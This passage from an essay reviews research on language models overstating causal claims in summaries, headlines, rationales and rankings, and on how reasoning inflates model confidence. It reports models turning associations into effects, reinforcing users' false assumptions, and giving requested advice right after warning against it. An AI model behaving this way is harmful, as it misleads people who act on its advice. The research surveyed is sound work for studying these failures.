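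Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations failed. Models that had tried a working fix almost always recommended it. Most of the others had never tested the right control by itself, or had found it but missed the right dose or combination. They still had to submit a recommendation, and because the grading ignores how confidently a model states it, a reckless guess received the same mark as one presented as a best guess to test first.

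## Summaries, headlines and statements of practical significance

When a model gives advice, there is usually no reference text that shows how strong its causal claims should be. A summary is easier to check because researchers can compare it with its source and count what the model added. Summaries also affect advice. If a manager asks what a study means for the company and the model misreports an association in the study as an effect, its advice will rest on a causal claim the study doesn't support.

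Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the most direct experiment on this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They first measured how often human authors used causal language in 194,631 social science articles that relied on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single point in time and can reveal associations but generally cannot support causal claims. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

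### Causal claims that the source did not make

According to the news site Silicon Canals, the team next took 28 real abstracts from leading journals and prepared four versions of each. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, summarised them, and so did 887 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who each read one version of one abstract. The table gives the share of summaries that made a causal claim.

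| Version of the abstract | GPT-4.1 | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with its causal wording | 99.3% | 71.3% |
| Same content in associational wording | 89.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, plus a note about the study's design | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| Original, plus the note and "AI" feedback on problems of interpretation | 30.3% | 59.4% |

Isch and colleagues warn that the two experiments measured different things, so comparing the rows does not establish that people are more careful than the model, or less careful once there is a note. The readers' experiment measured what people take away from an abstract, and their summaries may mix its content with what they already believed. The model's experiment measured how one system rewrites a text. The readers were also members of the public, so their results are weak evidence of how a professional would do the same job.

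The second row best isolates what GPT-4.1 adds. The rewritten abstracts contained no causal claims, so any causal claim in their summaries came from the model, and about nine in ten summaries had one. Removing the causal wording from the source lowered the rate by less than 10 percentage points, whereas keeping it and adding a note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own lowered the rate by nearly 58. GPT-4.1 could write associational summaries but seldom did unless the text mentioned causation, as Okumura's academic prompts did.

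Automated classifiers coded these summaries and may have misjudged some borderline phrases. But such errors would affect every row and are unlikely to explain the 48-point gap between the second and third rows.

Among human readers, the associational rewrite had the largest effect on the summaries, and the note's effect was not statistically significant. The note did reduce agreement when the researchers asked readers directly whether the study provided causal evidence, but the average answer stayed on the "agree" side of a seven-point scale.

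The researchers also asked readers whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, which is the question that matters for a decision. None of the three altered versions made a significant difference to the answers. Readers could become more doubtful about a study without becoming more doubtful about what an intervention would do. This resembles the gap between the models' academic answers and their advice.

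A more innocent explanation, however, is that most people already seem to have had a view about whether the effect was real, and learning that one study is weak is no reason to give up a belief that rests on something else. Another 218 participants answered the belief questions before and after reading an abstract, and reading it changed their beliefs only slightly.

### Plain language and real-world significance

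A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing the effect of asking for advice, because it varied the instruction and kept the articles the same. Isch and colleagues gave 100 articles to each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) with four different summarisation prompts. One prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13), and another asked for the findings' real-world significance. Silicon Canals reports that, with both of these prompts, every model made unhedged causal claims (those without a word such as "may" or "suggests") more often than the abstracts did.

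These models were given the finding, unlike those in five of Okumura's six advisory scenarios, but they still stated it more strongly when the user asked why it mattered.

Asking a model why a result matters could lead it to overclaim causal knowledge, because the question is easier to answer if the model assumes an effect. Suppose a study reported the success rates of the 200 firms. If the tool caused the gap, the result would matter because other firms should consider buying the tool. If the cause were unknown, an accurate answer would be much less exciting, perhaps only that the result justifies a trial. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an article from the authors' own university, describes these requests as asking for a study's "practical implications", which is already close to asking what to do.

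The plain-language result complicates this account, because asking for simpler words is not asking for anything practical. Simpler wording probably leads to overclaiming because ordinary English has many short causal verbs, while phrases such as "was associated with" sound technical. "The tool helps firms succeed" is simpler than "firms that use the tool succeed more often, but we don't know why". Some of the overclaiming in advice may therefore come from trying to be brief and readable, as advice usually has to be. Requesting both technical and plain advice on the same data could separate the effect of plain wording from the effect of giving advice.

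Missing information about the studies does not seem to explain the overclaiming. The researchers found no evidence that summaries of full articles differed from summaries of abstracts, for any model or prompt, although a full article normally describes its methods and often its limitations. The models were also able to write cautiously. When a prompt explicitly asked for caution, the rate of causal claims averaged 5.0% across the five models. The paper's main text lists GPT-4.1 as an exception to this improvement, but one of the figure captions mentions no exception. Every article was cross-sectional, so the experiment cannot show whether the same prompt would also make models too cautious when summarising a good randomised trial.

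### How often summaries turn into advice

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for recommendations directly. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them, and counted three ways in which a summary can go further than its source:

- A generic drops the numbers and describes a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
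- A present-tense claim turns what happened in one sample into something that holds now.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation. "OCD patients benefit from CBT", a form of talking therapy, becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

A text with at least one of these counted as having a generalised conclusion. Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 had one. When the models received a simple request for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40, and in the main statistical analysis no Claude model differed significantly from the sources. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models people use now.

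Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion (p = 0.02, just under the study's threshold of 0.025). ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Another possibility is that it gave the models no reason to treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy. The caution prompt in the five-model test had the opposite effect, but it named a different fault and most of the models were newer.

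The human comparison came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. The experts' summaries of 100 articles did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries of the same articles had almost five times the odds of generalising that the experts' summaries had. This is a better test of models against people than the one with 1,105 members of the public, because both groups summarised the same articles. But the experts were unusually careful writers, and others, such as university press offices, might have done worse.

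Recommendations were by far the rarest of the three additions. The published breakdown covers four older models. The table shows how many of each model's 200 summaries changed in each way after a simple request.

| Model | Became generic | Moved to present tense | Added a recommendation | Removed a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 41 | 5 | 7 |
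| Llama 2 70B | 53 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 2 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Together, the four models added a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries, about 2%, and removed a recommendation in 30. Across all the prompts, the rate of added recommendations ranged from 0.5% to 5%, compared with 6.5% to 26.5% for generics and 5% to 23.5% for the change of tense. Some of the added recommendations went only slightly beyond the abstract. For example, one abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider the diet.

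These models, at least, did not give advice when a user asked only for a summary, so most recommendations in practice probably appear because someone asked for them. The summary experiments do not show how that request affects the causal claims accompanying a recommendation.

They also measure something broader than causal overclaim. For the four models in the table, under every prompt, the number of summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as newly generalised equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. That change can extend a finding to people outside the study without adding a causal claim. In one of their examples, a study reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer.

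In another example, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had the disease in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns an association into an effect, and a reader could act on it. Peters and Chin-Yee list the example as a change of tense because their categories do not record whether a claim became causal. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100. The counts are therefore reliable, but they don't measure how many summaries overclaimed a cause.

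### Headlines about absurd correlations

An earlier experiment looked for causal claims in headlines, a form of writing that encourages exaggeration. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) asked three models to act as journalists and write headlines for 100 research abstracts. Each abstract reported a correlation from a website that collects meaningless correlations, such as a link between Taylor Swift's popularity and fossil fuel use in the British Virgin Islands. Three of the researchers classified each headline as correlational, causal with a word of doubt, directly causal, or neither.

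GPT-4o mini framed the correlation as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate the researchers considered close to the 22% an earlier study found in human-written press releases. When the user's request wrongly assumed that the abstract showed a causal relationship, all three models wrote more causal headlines. GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most, by 17%.

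All three models are now two years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Some of the headlines were also probably jokes. "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counts as a direct causal claim, but few readers would take it as one. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their later test with medical records by requiring a number instead of a headline.

The second version is still relevant because five of Okumura's advisory prompts also took a causal belief for granted. The lab behind the 2026 experiments reports a similar problem. *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania web page about the lab's research, states that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs, but gives no figures.

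### Faithful summaries of unsound claims

Comparing a summary with its source shows what the model added, but the source may be wrong. Data from the Nurses' Health Study, a large study of American nurses, linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. If an abstract based on the early data had stated that the therapy protects the heart, a faithful summary would have repeated the error. Peters and Chin-Yee say they did not check whether the claims in their sources were justified.

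A summary can go beyond its source and still be true. Suppose an abstract properly reports that smoking was associated with lung cancer in its sample, and a model summarizes this as "smoking causes lung cancer". The summary claims more than the abstract does, but other evidence established the causal link long ago. A strict comparison with the source would count the summary as an error, even though it would help someone deciding whether to smoke.

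Of the three experiments, the headline one comes closest to avoiding this problem, since nobody seriously believes that a singer's popularity drives fuel use on an island. But it does so only by using correlations that no real adviser would meet. Isch and colleagues' restriction to cross-sectional studies is a better compromise. Such studies can rarely justify a causal claim by themselves, so a summary that adds one very likely overclaims what the study shows, even if the claim is true.

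The choice of source text also matters. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Except in the social sciences and humanities, articles tended to make stronger claims in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model that summarises only the abstract could therefore be faithful to it and still sound more certain than the researchers did in the discussion.

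In the social sciences, the full text may be no safer than the abstract. When Isch and colleagues checked 25 articles with an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract, all 25 also made such a claim in the body. So did 11 of another 25 articles whose abstracts were purely descriptive. This may partly explain why giving models the full articles made no detectable difference.

A summary can also be complete if it reports only that "firms with the tool succeeded more often", whereas advice on whether to buy the tool depends on whether the tool contributed to that success. The pressure to assume an effect should therefore be greater in advice, but none of these experiments measured it there. Researchers could do so by adding just one prompt to the five-model test, asking what a reader should do in light of each article. They could then compare the causal claims in each model's advice with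 those in its summary of the same article.

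## Rationales: how giving reasons raises confidence

Advice usually comes with a rationale, whereas a summary can stop once it has reported a finding. A manager who asks whether to buy the tool will also want to know why. The only reason to be found in the figures for the 200 firms is that firms with the tool succeed more often, which is a reason to buy it only if the tool is the cause. A mechanism is a more satisfying reason, for example that the tool frees managers from routine work, so they make better decisions. Nothing in the figures supports this explanation, but it is plausible and answers the manager's question.

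Some rationales avoid overclaiming. "Run a pilot, because it costs far less than a tool that may be useless" gives a good reason whether or not the tool works. But finding such a reason takes some analysis of the decision, while inventing a mechanism takes only a general idea of what such tools do.

A stated mechanism also affects the rest of the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates the probability of each possible token from all the text so far, including its own. After writing "the tool frees managers from routine work", the model is more likely to discuss how to use the extra hours and less likely to doubt that there will be any, because that doubt would contradict the earlier text. Later parts of the answer, such as the budget, then treat as a premise what the model had only guessed to finish a sentence.

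Nobody seems to have tested this account on causal advice. The closest experiments measured models' confidence in their answers, mostly to quiz questions, and none recorded causal claims. Most also studied reasoning that models write before answering, whereas a rationale often follows the recommendation.

### More confidence in wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think through at least three steps first. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

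All seven models were more confident after reasoning. They also became more accurate, which could justify some extra confidence, but their confidence rose most when the answer was wrong. Part of that difference may be because the models started out less sure of their wrong answers, so their confidence had more room to rise.

Comparing only the questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts avoids most of these complications. The model's accuracy on those questions is the same under both prompts, so only its confidence can change. Fu and colleagues found that the expected calibration error on these questions, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew for all seven models. It rose from 6 to 21 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but only from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven. Across all the questions, GPT-4o's error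 shrank from 13 points to 11. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the harm was much greater in the weaker ones.

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when it doesn't support the answer. One question was which of four things is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model described all four as symptoms, including a slow heartbeat, but it then correctly chose the slow heartbeat as the answer. It was about 10 percentage points more confident in this choice than when it had answered without reasoning.

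### Implicit answer conditioning

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) proposed an explanation for such rises, which they call implicit answer conditioning, and tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. As the reasoning converges on a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it. The answer's probability then mostly reflects its agreement with the reasoning and is a weaker sign of whether it is right. In one example the correct answer was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 with or without reasoning, but its confidence in 3 rose sharply as the reasoning settled on that number.

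To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions on which the model's reasoning contained its final answer. They replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they blanked an equal number of random tokens. The score in the table measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

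| Text before the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

Reasoning made the model's confidence nearly useless for spotting errors, and hiding the answer reversed almost all of this effect. The length of the reasoning does not explain the effect, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence. Hiding the answer also helped on a set of mathematical questions, but blanking out random tokens did considerable harm there, so the control is harder to interpret.

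If the same thing happens in advice, a rationale that repeatedly mentions "the productivity gains" would make the gains more probable in the next sentence, regardless of the evidence for them. But the experiment measured probabilities inside the model. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) notes that people who use a deployed model generally can't see those, so a manager would see only the text.

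### Answers presented as the model's own

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be theirs. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with an answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. The researchers then asked how likely the answer was to be correct, using a true-or-false question, a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer was in the model's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

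Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of a question's four options in turn as the model's own answer, whether or not the model had chosen it, so three of the four were wrong. A consistent model's confidence in the four options would add up to about 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options were presented as the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

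The two versions differed in more than the position of the answer. In the percentage format, for example, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and that difference may explain some of the gap. The researchers also tested only questions with a known right answer, and they leave open whether the effect extends to more subjective tasks.

In many business conversations, the model recommends a tool and the manager then asks it to write the justification for the board. By then the recommendation is part of the conversation as the model's own answer, as in the experiment. But the answers in the experiment came without reasons, so it did not measure how much a rationale would add to the model's confidence.

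### Why some reasoning improves confidence

Other research, however, suggests that reasoning can improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, with ordinary models built on the same bases. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error was 13 percentage points for an ordinary Qwen model and 4 for its reasoning counterpart, although the two were about equally accurate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, improved their calibration on every reasoning benchmark tested.

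One reason for the conflict is that these studies measured different things.

| Measure | What it is | Typical effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer | Rises, whether or not the answer is right |
| Stated confidence | What the model replies when someone asks how sure it is | Mixed, but often better calibrated in reasoning models |
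| Agreement across samples | How often the model gives the same answer when it starts afresh | Usually a better guide to errors |

Welch and colleagues compared all three. Reasoning systematically inflated only the token probabilities. Agreement usually became more informative, probably because each run writes its own reasoning, so an accidental early mistake in one run need not recur in the others. But when the task was identifying pet breeds, where reasoning doesn't help much, the score for agreement fell by half. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models without any chat training were underconfident, as measured by agreement, when they reasoned about mathematics.

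For causal advice, a more serious weakness of agreement is that every run can make the same assumption. Okumura's models gave 1 cautious answer in 200 in the five advisory scenarios. Asking again would nearly always have produced another incautious answer, and that agreement would have been no evidence that AI works.

Stated confidence is the closest of the three to what a manager reads, but it depends on how someone asks for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number. Welch and colleagues' vision-language results were also less encouraging than Yoon's. On all four benchmarks, the self-assessments of a model trained to reason predicted errors less well than those of the ordinary version.

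The content of the reasoning also matters. Yoon and colleagues had both ordinary and reasoning models write out their reasoning, so their tests compared two styles of it. The reasoning models explored alternatives, backtracked and revised their conclusions, and their calibration steadily improved as they went on. The ordinary models' calibration did not steadily improve, and on one set of questions it was best before they had reasoned at all.

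The researchers then edited one reasoning model's text, removing the alternatives it had rejected and keeping only the steps that directly supported its final answer, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. Its accuracy on the trivia questions hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 4 percentage points to 16, about the same as the 15 points with no reasoning at all. On a second set of questions, the error was 20 points with the full reasoning, 34 with the edited version and 36 with none.

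This is the most useful of these results for understanding rationales, because a typical rationale resembles the edited text. It lists the reasons for the recommendation and leaves out the false starts. A model could therefore consider in its private reasoning that well-run firms may be the ones that buy the tool, then write to the manager only about the hours it saves. However, the experiment covered one model and two sets of factual questions, and it didn't examine what readers conclude from such a text.

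Adding words of doubt to a rationale may not make a model less confident. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, searched the reasoning of nine models for phrases that predict a high probability for the final answer. In one model, these phrases included "maybe" and "perhaps". The researchers then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and they report that this improved calibration without reducing accuracy. However, their table shows that one model's accuracy fell from 62% to 25% as its calibration error fell from 25 percentage points to 8. Telling models to use the phrases also lowered the calibration error for five of the nine, so it is doubtful that the phrases caused the overconfidence.

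A model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be poorly calibrated. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate figures such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. More reasoning effort made the ranges somewhat wider but did not reliably make them more accurate. An adviser estimating what a tool will save makes a similar but harder judgement, because the saving depends on the effect of an intervention.

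### People who explain and people who object

Explaining a claim makes people believe it more, as psychologists found long before language models existed. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility and then expressed more confidence that it was true. Koehler argued that people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, so they give other explanations less consideration. Tešić and Hahn report that later research has also consistently found this rise in confidence.

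Reading someone else's reasons may affect confidence less than giving one's own. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.8 without an explanation and 5.7 or 5.8 with one, depending on the kind of explanation.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested what happens when people give reasons for answers they have chosen themselves. In the experiment, 200 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered half the questions normally. For the other half, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then estimated the probability that they were right. One group wrote the best reason for their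 answer, another the best reason against it, and a third one of each.

Writing a supporting reason made no difference to calibration, while writing a reason against the answer improved it modestly. Writing both improved it only slightly, which could have been due to chance, and the objections in that group often only qualified the supporting reason. People also found objections hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 volunteers in the second group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, although including them did not change the result.

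In an earlier experiment with usable data from 68 volunteers, Koriat and colleagues asked for every reason for and against both answers and saw a larger improvement. Even then, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer, but about zero with the strength of the reasons against it.

Supporting reasons raised confidence in the experiments on explanation that Koehler reviewed, but not in the 1980 experiment. This is probably because Koriat's volunteers had already picked an answer, presumably with some reason in mind, so writing it down added nothing. In the experiments on explanation, people had to argue for a possibility that someone else had specified. Requests for advice can take either form. "Should we buy the tool, and why?" lets the model choose an answer first, as in the 1980 experiment. If the request is "Explain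 to the board how the tool will help us", the model has to defend a hypothesis it was given, and based on Koehler's account we would expect more overconfidence.

The human results closely match those from the edited reasoning. In both cases, supporting reasons alone left calibration about where it was without reasons, and considering the other side improved it. The underlying processes match less well. Koehler and Koriat attribute overconfidence to the evidence people look for and the weight they give it. Implicit answer conditioning requires no weighing of evidence, because it depends on how predictable an answer becomes once it appears in the text. Such conditioning could explain how a model gained confidence from reasoning that contradicted its choice, as with the slow heartbeat. Fu and colleagues quote the phrase "explaining is believing" from the human research, but they present the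 parallel only as an analogy.

### The same recommendation with and without reasons

None of this establishes that asking for a rationale makes a model overclaim causes. A model might give a mechanism and remain unsure of it, or be confident in a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tool's effect. Okumura's experiment cannot settle the question either, because the models were almost never cautious in response to the five advisory prompts that took action for granted, whether they had to write a plan or explain AI's benefits. Any further effect of asking for an explanation would therefore not show up in the results.

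A direct test would keep the recommendation fixed and vary only the request for reasons. Each conversation could begin with the success rates of firms with and without the tool, followed by a recommendation to adopt it in two departments, presented as the model's own. In a third of the conversations, the user would then ask for the reasons. In another third, the user would ask for a description of the figures about as long as the reasons, to control for the effect of writing more text. The rest would include neither request. Every conversation would end with the user asking how much adopting the tool would change a firm's chance of success and how sure the model is.

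The shared final question is necessary because an answer with reasons has more sentences in which to overclaim, so a count of causal claims would be biased against it. As in the factorial experiment, some versions should include strong evidence. Others should put the recommendation in the user's message, to measure how much it matters whether the recommendation appears to be the model's own.

If the models gave larger or more confident estimates after writing reasons than after describing the figures, writing the rationale would be changing their later claims. If the estimates were the same but the reasons cited many unsupported mechanisms, the overclaiming would be confined to the rationale. That would be easier to fix, but the board would still be reading unsupported causal claims.

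## Action items, rankings and required fields

An answer's format can imply a causal claim even if the answer gives no reasons. A manager with the figures for the 200 firms might ask for a list of action items, a ranking of what drives success, or a completed form for a dashboard. The action item "Reinvest the hours the tool saves" implies that the tool saves hours. A numbered list of drivers implies that everything on it affects success and that the first item affects it most. A form that requires a "main driver" leaves no way to answer that nobody knows.

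No published experiment seems to have varied any of these three formats, kept the data the same and counted the causal claims. Researchers have instead tested whether models fail to challenge false assumptions, invent missing information or answer unanswerable questions. These failings are similar to causal overclaiming, but a model could have one without the other.

### What an action item takes for granted

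A presupposition is something a sentence treats as already agreed. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example "As you know, we've completed the wall", where "know" signals that the wall is complete. Linguists identify a presupposition by negating the sentence or turning it into a question and checking whether the presupposition survives. For the action item "Reinvest the hours the tool saves", both "Don't reinvest the hours the tool saves" and "Should we reinvest the hours the tool saves?" still take the saving for granted. A board could therefore reject the action item and still come away believing that the tool saves time.

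"Buy the tool" has no such presupposition, but it still relies on an unstated causal assumption. "Time the reports of teams with and without the tool" assumes only that the comparison would be informative.

Listeners usually accept a plausible presupposition without comment, which linguists call accommodation. If someone mentions taking their dog to the vet, few people will ask whether they really own a dog, but a penguin would raise questions. The assumption that a tool saves hours is also plausible, so it is likely to go unquestioned. Sieker and colleagues tested three models on 1,104 German questions that wrongly placed politicians at rival parties' conferences, and GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its responses. They deliberately chose blatant falsehoods, so the result is a poor guide to how models treat plausible business assumptions.

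### Whether models challenge the user's assumptions

Users' requests contain presuppositions too, and a model that accepts one is likely to base its action items on it. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) tested 15 models on requests that assumed false claims circulating online. One request asked how schools might adjust their activities on high-sugar days such as Halloween to manage children's energy, which assumes the causal claim that sugar makes children hyperactive. The paper did not report causal claims separately.

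OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, reinforced the false claim in 26% of its responses, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 57%. But when the researchers used multiple-choice questions to ask Llama directly whether such claims were true, it was right 82% of the time. It must often have failed to challenge them for some reason other than ignorance. The same applies to models that are cautious about causes in academic answers but not in advice. All of these models are from early 2025 or before.

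*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six newer models on about 13,000 claims, each in five wordings. The mildest wording was a neutral question about the claim, and the strongest was a demand for an article with citations to support it. Even with reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% under the strongest wording. Some of that increase is obedience, since the user had asked for an article in favour of the claim. But the manager in one of Okumura's prompts makes much the same request by asking how to present AI's benefits to the board.

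Some of the claims were mixed, so the right response was to take neither side. The six models did this only 4% to 26% of the time, and reasoning made it rarer for four of them.

A model can also challenge an assumption and then give the advice that depends on it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra et al., 2026) used real patients' Reddit questions that contained assumptions a doctor had corrected. Of 100 such questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88 and still gave the requested advice in 73, so at least 61 of its answers did both. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected at least one in 78 and gave the advice in 60. In one example, a patient with diabetes and a red toe asked how to take out a splinter. GPT-5 warned the patient not to try this if the toe was red, and then explained how to do it.

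When GPT-5 was given a list of the false assumptions, it addressed them in all 100 answers but still gave the advice in 60. Doctors reviewed ten of its answers that contained a correction, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less. The business equivalent would be a long rollout plan with one sentence about correlation and causation at the top.

Models notice missing information less readily than contradictions. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) planted flaws in requests for recommendations of films, books, local businesses and other things. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were all in Okumura's experiment, noticed between 58% and 60% of the flaws. Across all 11 models, the average detection rate was 77% when a request depended on information the system did not have, but only 10% when the user had left out something needed for a definite recommendation.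 The models raised false alarms on only 0.55% of sound requests.

A manager's belief that a tool will raise productivity is usually unproven rather than false. In these experiments, the mixed claims and incomplete requests most resemble such a belief, and they also produced the worst results.

### Ranking three uncertain effects

Suppose a firm tests a new tool, a training course and a new workflow in three separate randomised trials. It estimates that they raise the success rate of its projects by 5, 4 and 3 percentage points. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so the true effect could easily be 4 points higher or lower than estimated. If the firm asks for a ranking, the tool will come first, the course second and the workflow third.

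The first two estimates differ by only 1 point. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the difference is 0.18 standard errors above zero. If the firm also considered every effect size equally plausible before the trials (flat priors), the chance that the tool really has a larger effect than the course is about 57%.

| Rank on the list | Change | Estimated effect | Chance that its effect is the largest |
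|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | 5 points | 44% |
| 2 | Training course | 4 points | 32% |
| 3 | Workflow | 3 points | 23% |

The whole order has about a 25% chance of being right, compared with 17% for a random order. If the estimates stayed the same, the firm would need about 87 times as much data to be 95% sure that the tool beats the course. Using one comparison group for all three trials would help a little, because part of the error would cancel out. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the tool beats the course would be 60%.

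The ranking can still be useful. If all three changes cost the same and the firm can afford only one, the tool is the best bet. But a reader who sees only the ranking might pay twice as much for the tool as for the workflow, or abandon the workflow, which has almost a one in four chance of being the best of the three.

### The Table 2 fallacy

When a manager at a firm asks which variable matters most, the analyst usually has one regression with many variables rather than three trials to compare. The regression estimates how the outcome varies with each variable while the others stay fixed. Reading all the coefficients as comparable causal effects is called the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers usually print them.

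Suppose a tool saves a team 4 hours a week, and each hour saved raises the satisfaction score of the team's clients by 2 points. If the tool has no other effect, adopting it raises the score by 8 points. Suppose also that the hours vary for other reasons and that nothing confounds the figures. If the analyst puts both the tool and the hours saved into the same regression, the coefficient for hours saved will be 2, but the tool's will be 0, because the tool makes no difference once the hours are fixed. A ranking by coefficient would put the tool last, although it is the only item on the list that the manager can buy.

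Both coefficients are correct, but the hours coefficient is the full effect of an extra hour, while the tool's coefficient is only the part of its effect that does not come from saving time. Including good management in the regression may remove confounding from the tool's coefficient, but something the regression omits may still confound the effect of good management.

Medical researchers have similar problems. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed 66 studies of risk factors, published in 2020 and 2021 in *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and their sister journals. "Risk factor" can simply mean something associated with a disease, but some of the studies also treated risk factors as targets for action. One found no statistically significant association between multiple sclerosis drugs and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this reinforced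 the advice to keep taking the drugs.

Thirteen of the studies chose their variables by stepwise selection, which adds or removes variables by statistical criteria and is not designed to control confounding. Only three included a diagram of the assumed causes. The review includes an example of the Table 2 fallacy but does not report how often it occurs. Only one of the two reviewers assessed the articles. Language models have presumably learned from many papers like these, but nobody has tested whether they repeat the fallacy when a user asks for a ranking of drivers.

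### Forms that require an answer

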